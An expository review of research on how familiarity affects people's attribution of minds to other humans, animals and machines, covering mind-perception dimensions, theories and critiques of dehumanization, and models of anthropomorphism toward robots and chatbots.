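# How familiarity changes whether people see a mind in other humans, animals and machines

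## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Mind attribution means judging that an entity can think, want or feel, or acting as if it could. People attribute minds to one another, to their pets, and occasionally to machines, such as a car that will not start. These judgments can change. Imagine a man who has despised the family next door for years and thinks of them mainly as a source of noise. A burst pipe forces the two households to share a kitchen for a month, and afterwards he worries whenever he hears his neighbour coughing through the wall. A real case looks superficially similar. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA (a program that replies to text with text) was sentient and had rights that nobody was honouring. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*,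 mention him as a sign that beliefs about machine minds carry moral weight.

Both men came to see a being that suffers or feels where they had not seen one before, but anecdotes cannot establish that familiarity caused the change. An engineer already inclined to look for a mind in software would have left much the same record. The question still matters in practice, because people act on what they take a machine to be. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after a close relationship with a chatbot that he perceived as sentient and asked for moral advice.

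### Three separate claims

Someone who says that getting to know others changes how we see them could mean any of the following:

- Contact restores a mind that people had denied to other humans.
- Contact leads people to grant a mind to non-humans.
- The judgment people reach after contact is more accurate than the one they started with.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If shared work helped two human groups notice each other's suffering by reducing the hostility between them, we couldn't conclude anything about chatbots, because most people who open a chatbot feel no hostility toward it. Contact with a chatbot could even make people less likely to see a mind in it, if its replies begin to repeat and they start to see the program behind them.

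We can judge whether someone has seen a mind accurately only if we have a standard to check against. Nobody seriously doubts that the neighbour can suffer, so the man who comes to see this has become more accurate. There is no agreed test for a chatbot, so someone who comes to believe that it can suffer could be right or wrong. Part of this difficulty applies to humans and animals too. Koban and Banks (2023) point out in *It feels, therefore it is* that people never observe another's inner states and have to infer them from behaviour, so a display with no feeling behind it can mislead them. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, set aside whether machines are conscious and study what follows when people think they are. That separation is sound, provided nobody later treats a rise in attribution as evidence about the machine itself.

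Familiarity is the first-hand acquaintance with an entity that a person has built up over time. Contact is actual interaction, which varies in amount and in how pleasant, equal and cooperative it is. Exposure is any encounter, so a person who reads a chatbot's transcripts or watches a robot across a room has had exposure without contact. The effects of novelty and of cues can both be mistaken for effects of familiarity. A novelty effect is a response to a new thing that fades as the thing becomes familiar. A cue is a feature that prompts people to attribute a mind, such as a face, a voice or talk of feelings. A month of conversation with a chatbot increases familiarity and usually provides more cues as well, so if the user ends up believing that the chatbot has feelings, either may be the cause.

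"Dehumanization" means perceiving or treating human beings as less than fully human, on some accounts by denying them mental capacities. A chatbot isn't human, so a person who regards it as a mere program has not dehumanized it, and a person who comes to think it feels has not reversed a dehumanization. Some researchers do extend the term to machines, as in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Attributing human characteristics, especially mental ones, to a non-human is usually called anthropomorphism. The cases of the neighbour and the chatbot may both involve a change in mind attribution, but whether the same process produces the change in both is a separate question.

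### Agency and felt experience

Until 2007 most researchers assumed that people see minds along a single scale, from less mind to more. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this assumption with an online survey. They presented 13 characters: seven living human forms (a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent), a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot built to respond to people with facial expressions and babble. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain. The respondent compared the characters in all 78 possible pairs, marking on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of it. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

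The researchers then averaged the scores for each character on each capacity and checked which capacities went together. If the characters that score high on fear also score high on hunger, the two capacities correlate. Factor analysis is a way to find the smallest set of underlying dimensions that can reproduce such a pattern of correlations, and here two were enough. Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure lay mostly along one dimension, which the researchers called Experience. Self-control, morality, memory and planning lay mostly along the other, which they called Agency, the capacity to plan, decide and act. Because "experience" can also mean what someone gains from long acquaintance, "felt experience" is a safer name for the capacity to have sensations and emotions.

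Adults scored high on both dimensions. Respondents gave the baby a good deal of felt experience and little agency, and God the reverse, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) reports that the dog, like the baby, was rated high in felt experience and low in agency, while the robot was rated moderate in agency and low in felt experience. Ladak and colleagues put the robot's felt experience at roughly the level of the dead woman's. Machines have continued to rate low on felt experience. In Ladak and colleagues' own survey of 975 American adults, respondents rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

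Gray and colleagues also found that the two dimensions relate to different moral judgments. When participants judged which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated at 0.85 with felt experience and only 0.26 with agency across the 13 characters. When they judged which would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with felt experience. So a person who comes to credit a chatbot with better planning sees more agency in it, but agency is only weakly related to concern about hurting it. Any study of familiarity therefore has to report which of the two dimensions changed.

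There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Each of those correlations is based on only 13 points, one per character. The paper reports that felt experience explains 88 per cent of the variance and agency 8 per cent. These figures make agency seem unimportant, but they describe the solution before the authors rotated the two dimensions into their final positions. Squaring and adding the loadings in the study's supplement gives each dimension a little under half of the variance. Consciousness loads almost equally on both dimensions (0.71 on felt experience, 0.69 on agency), so a survey that asks whether a chatbot is "conscious" may collect some answers about feeling and others about thinking.

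The most important limit for the question of familiarity is that respondents had never met the baby, the dog or the robot. They had only a photograph and a line or two of text. The text was not neutral, since it presented the dog as Charlie, "a beloved member of the Graham family", and the frog as a typical inhabitant of ponds. One of nine comparisons between groups of respondents was between dog owners and everyone else, but the differences described concern religion, belief in an afterlife and political party. The map shows where people place strangers, so it cannot show whether getting to know them would change their placement.

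There is also a dispute about what the two dimensions are dimensions of. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the 2007 study and got the same result. They then changed the task. In place of comparing many characters on one capacity, each participant judged one character, at first either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. Three groups of capacities emerged, in four studies running:

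- body, which included hunger, pain and tiredness;
- heart, which included embarrassment, pride and guilt;
- mind, which included remembering, seeing and making choices.

On their reading, agency and felt experience describe how people sort beings, while body, heart and mind describe how people think a mental life is put together. The difference matters especially for machines. The 2007 scheme counts both pain and pride as felt experience, but a user could coherently think that a chatbot takes pride in its work and never feels pain. Researchers still commonly use the two-dimensional scheme, and it works well enough as long as one remembers that a single score for "experience" can hide this kind of split.

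### Believing, reacting and granting moral standing

An elderly woman might own a robotic puppy. Asked whether it feels anything, she says of course not, because it has a battery. When a visitor drops it, she gasps and strokes its head. Asked whether the visitor wronged the puppy, she says no, though he might have been more careful with her things. She doesn't believe the puppy feels, but she reacts as if it did. She also grants it no moral standing, meaning she thinks nobody owes it anything for its own sake. Another owner might combine belief, reaction and moral judgment differently. A closely related idea is perceived personhood, which means being treated as someone people can owe something to and have a relationship with.

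Philosophers have long noted that people can react to something as if it had a mind without believing that it has one. Theriault and Young (2014) observe that people can credit a car or a clock with an agenda and still understand that real mental states may require something like a brain. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, likewise distinguish treating a machine as if it felt from a deep judgment that it does. Jaime Banks found a similar gap in a 2019 survey, which Guingrich and Graziano review. Banks assigned 469 people to one of four agents named Ray, three of them machines of varying human likeness and one a human. Participants explained Ray's behaviour in short scenarios, such as one involving a white lie, and trained raters noted whether the explanations appealed to mental states. Banks also asked participants directly whether Ray had a mind. People explained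 the humanlike machines' behaviour in mental terms, but doing so did not correlate with saying that the machine had a mind.

People can also believe that one thing is more able to feel than another, yet give it less moral standing. Ladak and colleagues surveyed people about 26 entities, including a robotic puppy called Jennie. Respondents rated the puppy's capacity to feel pain and pleasure at about 17 out of 100 on average, the highest score of any machine and slightly higher than a river's. But they rated the river well above the puppy on how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves. Perceived feeling did predict moral concern across the machines in the survey, but people also have other reasons to protect things. The survey's description of the river mentioned fresh water and ecosystems, and some respondents were probably thinking of those who depend on it.

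A claim that familiarity leads people "to see a mind" in machines is thus ambiguous until someone says which of these changed. Daily contact may well change a person's reactions long before it changes their beliefs, or without changing their beliefs at all.

### How researchers measure mind attribution

Researchers most often use rating scales. Participants rate how much they agree that an entity can feel fear or plan actions, and researchers average the answers into a score for each dimension. Gray and Wegner, for example, asked about pain and fear to measure felt experience, and about planning and self-control to measure agency.

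Researchers can ask people directly whether something has a mind or is conscious, yes or no. The answers can differ from what people's ratings of its capacities would suggest. Koban and Banks pooled six studies in which 967 people watched or met a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Just over half said that the robot had a mind, although its average rating for the capacity to feel emotion was below the midpoint of the scale in every study. Still, each extra point on the seven-point emotion scale multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.8, more than for any other group of capacities.

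Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they help a robot, hesitate to damage it, or give up money for it. These measures come closest to capturing reactions, but the motive behind an act is often unclear. In a laboratory study by Srinivasan and Takayama, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, a robot brought participants food during a film and then asked for help tidying the room. Participants who rated the robot as more agentic helped it sooner, but they may have done so without thinking it could feel.

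Some researchers also record brain activity, usually with a scanner, in regions that respond when people think about what someone else believes or wants. This method can detect responses that participants would not report, and it does not depend on how they understand a word like "mind". But the same regions may become active when a person follows a fictional character's plans, so researchers cannot tell from the signal alone whether someone believes an entity has feelings or is briefly treating it as if it does.

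## Theories of dehumanization and what they predict about contact

Psychologists disagree about what the man who thought of his neighbours as a source of noise failed to see in them. He may have seen them as having a narrower range of feelings, or as less civilized, or he may just not have thought about what they might want. Contact can restore only what was missing, so each account predicts a different change from a month in a shared kitchen. Some critics doubt that anything was missing, and think the man saw his neighbours' minds perfectly well but disliked what he saw.

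### Feelings and traits that people withhold

Around 2000, the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues shifted their focus from genocide and torture to milder bias between groups at peace. According to *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019), they informally asked people which attributes were uniquely human, then concentrated on the emotions people named. Researchers distinguish primary emotions, such as fear and excitement, which people also attribute to animals, from secondary emotions, such as embarrassment and regret, which people attribute only to humans. They ask participants which emotions fit their own group (the ingroup) and which fit another group (the outgroup). Participants tend to attribute more secondary emotions to the ingroup than to the outgroup, but about as many primary emotions to each, a pattern Leyens called infrahumanization.

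*The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) reviews examples such as French-speaking Belgians' views of Flemish-speaking ones. It also mentions an exception from after Hurricane Katrina, when Black and Latino participants attributed fewer negative secondary emotions to White victims than to Black and Latino victims, but White participants attributed them about equally to Black and White victims.

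The emotions people deny to outgroups resemble Weisman and colleagues' "heart" category. Infrahumanization doesn't affect the "body" category, which includes hunger and pain, so someone can infrahumanize an outgroup and still be quite sure that its members suffer. If Leyens was right, familiarity should lead people to notice the outgroup's regret and embarrassment but have little effect on ratings of fear or rage, which people already attribute to the outgroup.

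The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam widened the idea in 2006. He and his colleagues had asked participants how far each attribute on a list sets humans apart from other species, and how far each is characteristic of humans. The answers to the two questions differed. Civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity set humans apart. Emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, agency and depth were characteristic of humans, whether or not animals share them. To deny people civility and rationality, Haslam argued, is to liken them to animals, while to deny them warmth and emotional depth is to liken them to machines. (His "agency" sits with warmth, so it does not match the agency of Gray and colleagues.)

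The two forms of dehumanization can occur separately. In work that Kteily and colleagues summarize, Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people lower than themselves on the warm, emotional attributes and higher on the civilized ones. Italians likened Haitians to animals and Japanese people to machines, and in each case those who did so more were less willing to help earthquake victims from that country.

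Haslam's scheme implies that the kind of contact matters as much as the amount. Suppose a woman finds the family across the landing cold and mechanical. Ten years of polite greetings on the stairs would give her plenty of evidence that they are civil, which she never doubted, but little evidence that they are warm. Seeing the father break down one evening might change her view of them more.

### Blatant dehumanization

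Participants in these studies rate emotions or traits and usually don't realize that the researchers are measuring humanity. Kteily and colleagues thought that such subtle measures miss open dehumanization, such as football fans throwing bananas at Black players. They introduced the "Ascent of Man" scale, which shows participants a row of five silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. Participants move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how evolved they consider the average member of each group, and the researchers subtract the outgroup's score from the ingroup's.

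In the first study, researchers analysed the answers of 172 Americans. Participants placed European groups and the Japanese about level with Americans, but placed Arabs 10.6 points lower on average and Muslims 14.0 points lower. The instructions said that some people "seem no different than lower animals", which could have made harsh answers seem acceptable, so the researchers gave the scale to another 96 Americans without any instructions and got nearly identical ratings.

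The slider records where a person places a group on a scale of biological and cultural progress. A rating of 77 for Muslims could mean that the person thinks they plan badly, feel less, or merely behave badly. Blatant dehumanization, which the slider measures, rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombings and after the murder of a British soldier in Woolwich, whereas subtle dehumanization did not. Blatant dehumanization also strongly predicted support for torture and retaliation.

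Kteily and colleagues expected blatant dehumanization where an outgroup has low status, competes with the ingroup or seems threatening. They also found it more often among people who think some groups should dominate others. So familiarity should reduce it where it makes a group less threatening or gives people equal status. But an employer who has known his servants for thirty years may still see them as less human.

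### A failure to think about someone's mind

Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske, then both at Princeton, made the most direct claim that people can fail to see a mind in others. They started from a model in which people judge groups on warmth (whether the group means them well) and competence (whether it can act on its intentions). Groups that seem to lack both, such as homeless people and drug addicts, elicit disgust, which people can also feel toward objects. In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (2006), Harris and Fiske predicted that people would not think about such groups in the way they usually think about other people.

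Researchers put ten students in a brain scanner and showed them 48 photographs of eight social groups. The students chose whether each photograph made them feel pride, envy, pity or disgust. The researchers were mainly interested in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is reliably more active when people think about people than when they think about objects. Activity there rose significantly for the groups that elicited pride (such as Olympic athletes), envy (rich people) and pity (elderly people), but not for homeless people and addicts. Photographs of those two groups were instead accompanied by activity in the insula and amygdala, a pattern consistent with disgust.

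Twelve other students looked at pictures of objects. Vomit and an overflowing toilet produced no significant activity in the region. A stack of money and a sports car, chosen to elicit envy, produced a little activity, apparently because the students were thinking about the rich person who owned them.

This result is easy to overstate, because ten people is a very small sample and a response that misses a strict threshold may still be there. When Harris and Fiske looked only at the part of the region that had responded to all three other kinds of group, they did find a response to homeless people and addicts, though it was weaker (an effect size of 0.30, against 0.41 to 0.50 for the others). They also caution that the region is involved in more than social thinking.

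The most useful result on familiarity comes from a 2007 follow-up, in which Harris and Fiske had participants either estimate the age of the person in a photograph or judge which food that person would like. The region responded more strongly to the groups that elicit disgust when participants thought about food preferences than when they estimated age. In their earlier paper, Harris and Fiske mention a similar pattern for race. White participants who looked at Black faces had heightened amygdala and insula activity when they treated the faces as members of a category, but not when they treated them as individuals.

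If dehumanization is a lapse of attention, a very small amount of the right kind of contact could reverse it. A volunteer who once asks a homeless man whether he takes sugar has to consider what the man wants, which a commuter who has walked past him every morning for six years may never have done. A question about someone's preferences more or less forces people to think about that person's mind. The experiment shows that people can do this for groups they find disgusting, but it doesn't show whether they keep doing it when nobody asks them such a question.

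### Connection to some people and distance from others

None of these accounts addresses how contact with one person changes the way people see everyone else. Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley studied this in *Social Connection Enables Dehumanization* (2012). In the first three of their four experiments, some participants thought about people they were close to. These participants then attributed fewer humanlike mental states to distant others than a control group did, or were more willing to say that treating others like animals is acceptable, according to the press release *Connection Disconnection* on PR Newswire.

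In the fourth experiment, 59 people in Chicago completed the study with either a friend or a stranger in the room. They saw photographs of 11 men, described as terrorist detainees who had helped to plot the attacks of September 11, and answered questions about the men and about interrogation by waterboarding and electric shock. Those with a friend saw the detainees as less human and found harsh treatment more acceptable. Pacific Standard's *Strong Social Bonds Promote Health, Belonging — and Torture* quotes the researchers' conclusion that connection brings people closer to each other but moves them further from those they are not connected to.

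One explanation is that people who feel connected have less need to look for company and so less reason to wonder what a stranger is thinking. In *Q&A with Kellogg Prof. Adam Waytz* (The Daily Northwestern, 2011), Waytz also said he recognized the feeling of being overextended, with many social obligations drawing on limited social resources. The result of the fourth experiment could also arise because people feel freer to voice harsh opinions about terrorists beside a friend than beside a stranger. The detainees were also among the most hated targets the researchers could have picked, so the result may not extend to ordinary strangers.

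Even so, the finding contradicts any simple rule that more contact leads people to see more mind in others. Two households that become close over a burst pipe might take less interest in the family upstairs. Studies that measure only how participants see the people they met would miss this effect, and some researchers have asked whether human-like AI similarly harms the way people see each other. Loneliness seems to have the opposite effect, making people readier to see humanlike qualities. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, therefore treat anthropomorphism and dehumanization together.

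### Cruelty that needs a victim with a mind

Several writers think that theories of dehumanization misread cruelty. The philosopher Kate Manne argued in 2016 that researchers overstate how much recognizing others as human disposes people to treat them decently, according to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021). The psychologist Paul Bloom has made a related argument, as has Johannes Lang, who studied violence in the Nazi camps. People who humiliate prisoners do so because a prisoner can feel shame, and revenge needs a victim who understands what is happening and why. People who kill rats do not make the rats watch each other die, put them on trial, or tell them that they are vermin. Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who killed several people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and claimed to be punishing women who had ignored him. He was furious because he thought that women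 could choose whom to love and had not chosen him.

Over developed this line of thought into seven challenges, several of which concern the evidence. Nazi propagandists called Jews parasites, but often in the same text they also called them swindlers, traitors and deceivers, which a parasite cannot be. Rwandan propagandists compared Tutsis to snakes, but comparing people to an animal need not be an insult, since American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Being seen as less than fully human also does not reliably put people in danger. People think of babies as lacking rationality and refinement, yet look after them with great devotion. Harris and Fiske's drug addicts present a similar problem, since people who condemn addicts often complain of their greed, which is a state of mind, and their lack of self-control.

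Her most damaging criticism is of the questionnaires. Participants in Haslam's research compared humans with other species, which produced mostly flattering attributes. Over suggests asking instead how humans differ from angels. People would then probably mention spite, greed and jealousy, which are just as human as refinement and which people readily attribute to outgroups. A scale that omits these traits will record ordinary dislike as a denial of humanity. *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention That Reduces Dehumanization* (Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri, 2023) illustrates the problem. Its participants rated how well Muslims fit words such as "refined", "mature" and "responsible", as well as "savage", "aggressive" and "cold-hearted". Anyone who dislikes Muslims will get a high dehumanization score on this scale, whatever they believe about Muslims' minds.

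Supporters of infrahumanization argued that favoritism can't fully explain the effect, because people also attribute more of the unpleasant secondary emotions, such as guilt and remorse, to their own group. But guilt and remorse, though unpleasant to feel, reflect well on a person. Enock, Tipper and Over therefore separated emotions by whether they are prosocial or antisocial. Participants attributed fewer of the prosocial human emotions to outgroups than to their own group, and more of the antisocial ones. This fits with people liking their own group better, and is hard to explain if they see less human emotion in outgroups overall.

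### Replies to the objection

Researchers in the field did not accept Over's critique. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, call its target "an unrecognizable straw man". They define dehumanization as seeing a person or group as lacking humanness to some degree, so cases where perpetrators plainly recognize their victims as people are not counterexamples. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, consider the objections exaggerated but the suggestions for research useful. They treat humanity as a category organized around a prototype. People could therefore regard a group as human but not typical of humans, just as a penguin is a bird but a poor example of one.

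This deals with the more dramatic version of Over's argument but does not solve the problem with the questionnaires. If humanness comes in degrees and spite is part of it, people who consider a group unusually spiteful see it as more human in that respect, even if they see it as less human in others, and researchers would need a reason to count only the loss.

There is also evidence that blatant dehumanization is more than dislike. Kteily and colleagues found that it predicts hostile attitudes and behaviour over and above prejudice. This supports the distinction, although two imperfect measures of the same hostility could also each improve a prediction. Bruneau and colleagues (2018) found that people's brain responses differ when they rate a group on dehumanization and when they rate how much they dislike it. People are apparently judging something other than dislike when they make the dehumanization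 rating, but the scans do not show whether they are judging the group's mind.

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) give the most informative reply to the objection, and they concede half of it. They distinguish harm people do to get something else from harm people think the victim deserves. They measure dehumanization strictly as the denial of mental capacities. Participants rated whether victims can make plans and feel pain, love, compassion, anger and hatred, so the list includes unflattering capacities.

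In the first experiment (187 people), participants who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal testing, with a correlation of −0.39. For murderers and enemy soldiers, the correlation between perceived mind and approval of killing them was −0.01. The −0.39 figure combines people with animals, which may account for some of it. The second experiment avoided combining them by asking 101 people about drone strikes, described either as killing Iraqi civilians by accident or as killing terrorists. The less mind participants saw in the civilians, the more they approved of the strikes (−0.34), and the correlation was strongest for the capacity to feel pain and suffer (−0.44). Approval was not related to how much mind participants saw in the terrorists.

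Dislike alone does not easily explain these results, because the ability to feel pain is neither a virtue nor a fault. The results also suggest that denying people's capacity to feel does harm mainly by making others indifferent to them. Rai and colleagues think that comparing Jews to rats may have reduced the wider German public's sympathy more than it fueled Nazi officials' hatred.

The third experiment comes closest to testing familiarity, though the researchers did not design it for that. They asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for two million dollars or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some participants knew him only as "a man". Others read that he was John, 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Participants were less willing to hurt John for money than the nameless man (3.90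 versus 4.64 on a seven-point scale), but the description made almost no difference when the motive was punishment (4.13 versus 4.04). However, the difference in the description's effect between the two motives fell just short of statistical significance, and the harm was hypothetical.

The last two experiments reversed the order. After imagining pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for ten dollars, people saw less mind in him than people who had imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). When the stranger was evil and asleep, people who imagined punishing him saw more mind in him than those who did not (3.60 against 2.98). How much mind people see in someone depends partly on what they plan to do to him. A correlation between contact and perceived mind could arise in the same way, if people who mean to treat a group well both seek out its members and see more mind in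 them.

### What this means for contact

If the critics are right that most of what researchers call dehumanization is dislike, contact could make people like a group better without changing how much mind they see in it. After the burst pipe, the man stops believing that his neighbours slam doors to annoy him and starts to think they are sorry about the noise. Both beliefs attribute a mental state to the neighbours, so he need not see more mind in them than before. A questionnaire that measures humanity by asking about refinement, maturity and responsibility would still show a large gain.

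If instead he had never thought about his neighbours' feelings, he should come to rate their capacity for pain and fear higher and become more willing to go to some trouble to help them. If he was angry with them over a real grievance, seeing their minds more clearly might not help at all. Over warns that asking people to reflect on an outgroup's humanity could backfire by drawing attention to its supposed malice.

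Researchers can tell these cases apart in a trial of contact if they measure liking separately and ask about spite and pain as well as refinement and guilt. Capozza, Di Bernardo and Falvo (2017) did part of this in *Intergroup Contact and Outgroup Humanization*. They had Italian participants practise a simulated approach to Moroccan faces, chose human and non-human traits that were equally favourable, and set out to control for attitudes. They found that the training led participants to attribute uniquely human traits, such as rationality and morality, more strongly to Moroccans. People still admire these traits, so we learn little from the result about whether the participants came to see Moroccans as more able to suffer.

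## Theories of why people see minds in non-humans

Theories of dehumanization have to explain why people overlook or discount the minds of other humans, even their neighbors. Theories of why people see minds in non-humans have to explain the opposite. For example, a woman might tell her robot vacuum cleaner to stop sulking under the sofa, even though she knows roughly how it works and would be embarrassed if a visitor overheard her. Psychologists and philosophers have several explanations for this behavior, which differ on whether she will still be doing it in five years.

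### Knowledge of people as a starting point

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphize, and much of the later research builds on it. A man may plead with his car on a cold morning and treat it as an object that afternoon. The theory attributes such differences to three factors, one concerning what people know and two concerning what they want.

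Everyone knows a great deal about being a person, and people draw on this knowledge first when they explain what a non-human does. When a robot vacuum stops in the middle of the carpet, its owner first thinks that it is tired or has lost its way. She can correct this explanation if she knows something relevant about vacuums, for instance that the battery lasts forty minutes, and thinks of it at the time. Otherwise, she keeps her first explanation.

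Two motives affect how inclined people are to explain non-humans in human terms. One is the need to understand and predict their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. "It wants to get back to its dock" may be a poor explanation of what a robot vacuum is doing, but it is better than none. The other is the need for company, or sociality motivation, which gives lonely people a reason to see a mind in something non-human.

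Familiarity should lower anthropomorphism through two of these factors. After a month, the owner knows about the battery and the sensor that registers a black rug as a staircase, and she can use this knowledge to correct her first thought. She can also predict the machine quite well, so she no longer needs moods to explain what it does.

Knowing how a machine works does not relieve a person's need for company. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening. Because he wants company, he pays attention to anything in its replies that looks like affection. This makes the conversations feel friendlier, and he becomes attached, which gives him another reason to look for affection. In this case, familiarity increases anthropomorphism. This argument assumes that a bond sustains the need for company. If the chatbot satisfied that need, his motive would weaken and he might begin to see less of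 a mind in it. Experiments that assign people to talk with chatbots can test whether social need has the predicted effect.

Knowing an animal or machine better also does not necessarily make people see less mind in it. A new dog owner may think her dog looks guilty when she finds a chewed shoe. Years later, after noticing that it gives her the same look whenever she raises her voice, she may conclude that it is frightened. She no longer attributes a human emotion to the dog, but she still thinks it feels something. The theory predicts that familiar animals and machines will seem less human, but they may still seem to have minds.

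The two motives may also draw attention to different parts of the mind. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) asked 224 Americans to imagine working for a government agency and to divide $100 million among task forces studying an enemy country. Participants asked to predict the country's actions gave about $66 million to studying its purposes and plans, and about $34 million to studying its emotions and feelings. Those asked to form an alliance with it split the money 60 to 40. In another experiment, 306 people imagined dealing with China. Those seeking an alliance rated China as more deserving of moral care and more of a victim in a trade war than those trying to predict its actions did (3.93 against 3.54 on a seven-point scale).

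If this carries over to machines, someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets should become interested in its goals, and the widower in its feelings. But China and a chatbot are very different, so the finding may not carry over. The experiments also measured what people thought was worth finding out, not what they believed was there. In the China experiment, people who focused more on feeling did not give noticeably higher ratings for moral care. The wish for an alliance may have separately increased both the focus on feeling and the ratings for moral care.

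The theory allows familiarity to either increase or decrease anthropomorphism, so measuring only those two things can't test it. Researchers can test it by also measuring how well people predict the machine and how lonely they are. If people who learned to predict a robot saw just as much humanity in it as before, and lonely people saw no more than anyone else, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

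### A peak and then a decline

The three-factor theory has no timetable. Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg, in *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics*, sketched one for people who deal repeatedly with the same robot. Before the first meeting, a person already has some readiness to anthropomorphize it, which depends on their personality, the robot's design and the purpose of the meeting. Three phases follow:

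- **Initialization** lasts from a few seconds to a couple of hours. Anthropomorphism rises to a peak because the robot is new.
- **Familiarization** lasts up to several days. The user learns to predict the robot, its apparent complexity disappears, and it comes to seem more like a tool.
- **Stabilization** follows. Anthropomorphism settles below the peak, at a level that may be zero or well above it.

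Unexpected behaviour can interrupt the decline. A robot that has always taken the same route to the kitchen might one day go round the other side of the table. The user may credit it with more thought than before if she takes this for a decision, or with less if she takes it for a fault. Her interpretation matters more than the real cause, so a software bug that looks deliberate can make the robot seem cleverer.

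The authors call their report preliminary. They based it on a literature review, a field study of vacuum robots in people's homes and two experiments with children that were still running. They drew the curve without fitting it to measurements. Studies of people who live with robots provide a better test.

The model is vague about the final level of anthropomorphism. That level depends on the person, the robot and the setting, and can be zero or higher, so nearly any long-term result would fit. The model does predict the order of events, though, so a slow rise over many weeks with no early peak would count against it.

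Even a clear decline could have more than one explanation. The vertical axis of the curve shows observable signs of anthropomorphism, presumably behaviors such as greeting or scolding the robot. An owner who stops greeting her robot vacuum cleaner may no longer think it has moods, or she may have run out of things to say to it. Couples who have been married for thirty years also comment less on each other's habits, though each still believes the other has a mind.

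### Machines that keep talking

An attentive owner will see all of a vacuum cleaner's few behaviors within days. But a chatbot can keep producing sentences its user has never read, so it is unclear whether the familiarization phase would ever finish.

In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) argue that people sense a mind in a chatbot mainly because it surprises them. They coined "noosemia" for what happens when someone is astonished by a chatbot's reply, cannot work out how the program produced it, and begins to sense a mind behind the words. They compare the user to a spectator at a magic show, who knows there is a trick and is enchanted anyway. They call the withdrawal of this impression "a-noosemia". If surprise causes the impression, it should weaken as people get used to one chatbot and return when they use a markedly better version. Over long-term use it would then peak several times,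 rather than once as Lemaignan and colleagues drew it. De Santis and Rizzi acknowledge that they offer no way to measure noosemia, an idea that grew partly out of De Santis's first conversation with ChatGPT in 2022.

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, predicts nearly the opposite. She expects people's responses to a system to depend on how fully it reproduces the signals of fluent conversation, such as replying at the right moment and to the point, whatever they believe about the system and however new it is to them. She argues that throughout human evolution only living bodies held such conversations, so people evolved to treat fluent talk as a sign of an agent. Masks, puppets and recorded voices only partly broke this connection, because there was still a living person behind them. Chatbots provide all the signals without the living body. On this view, people's responses would change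 little after a lecture on language models or two years of daily use, but would change if the chatbot's manner did.

Macrine's hypothesis concerns momentary responses, such as feeling reassured when a chatbot "listens" or apologizing to a coding assistant for unclear instructions. It could be right about these even if the same users became steadily more sceptical when asked what they believe. One objection is that people get used to many things that evolution prepared them to notice. For example, a guest jumps when the pipes bang in the night, while the owner of the house sleeps through it. Macrine could answer that the pipes make the same noise every night, whereas each reply in a conversation provides new signals. That is plausible for a varied conversation, but less so for a chatbot that has begun to repeat itself.

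Long use might also change how seriously people mean it when they say a machine has a mind. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes sincere attributions of mind from playful ones, like those people make about characters in a novel. He argues that a playful attitude is psychologically unstable when developers have designed a system to be taken seriously. Someone who starts a romance with a chatbot as a game might therefore come to mean it. Repetition alone is not enough, since readers return to the same fictional detective for forty years without worrying that he is in pain, though the detective, unlike a chatbot, doesn't interact with them.

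### Predicting a thing and feeling for it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and this distinction could settle part of the disagreement. The first is to use physics, as with a falling stone. The second is to rely on the thing's design, as with an alarm clock that will ring at seven because somebody set it to. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

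A person playing chess against a computer readily treats it as if it had beliefs and desires. She can't follow its millions of calculations, but she can reason that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "knows" that her bishop is threatening it, so it will probably move the queen. Such predictions are often right, and each success gives her another reason to think this way.

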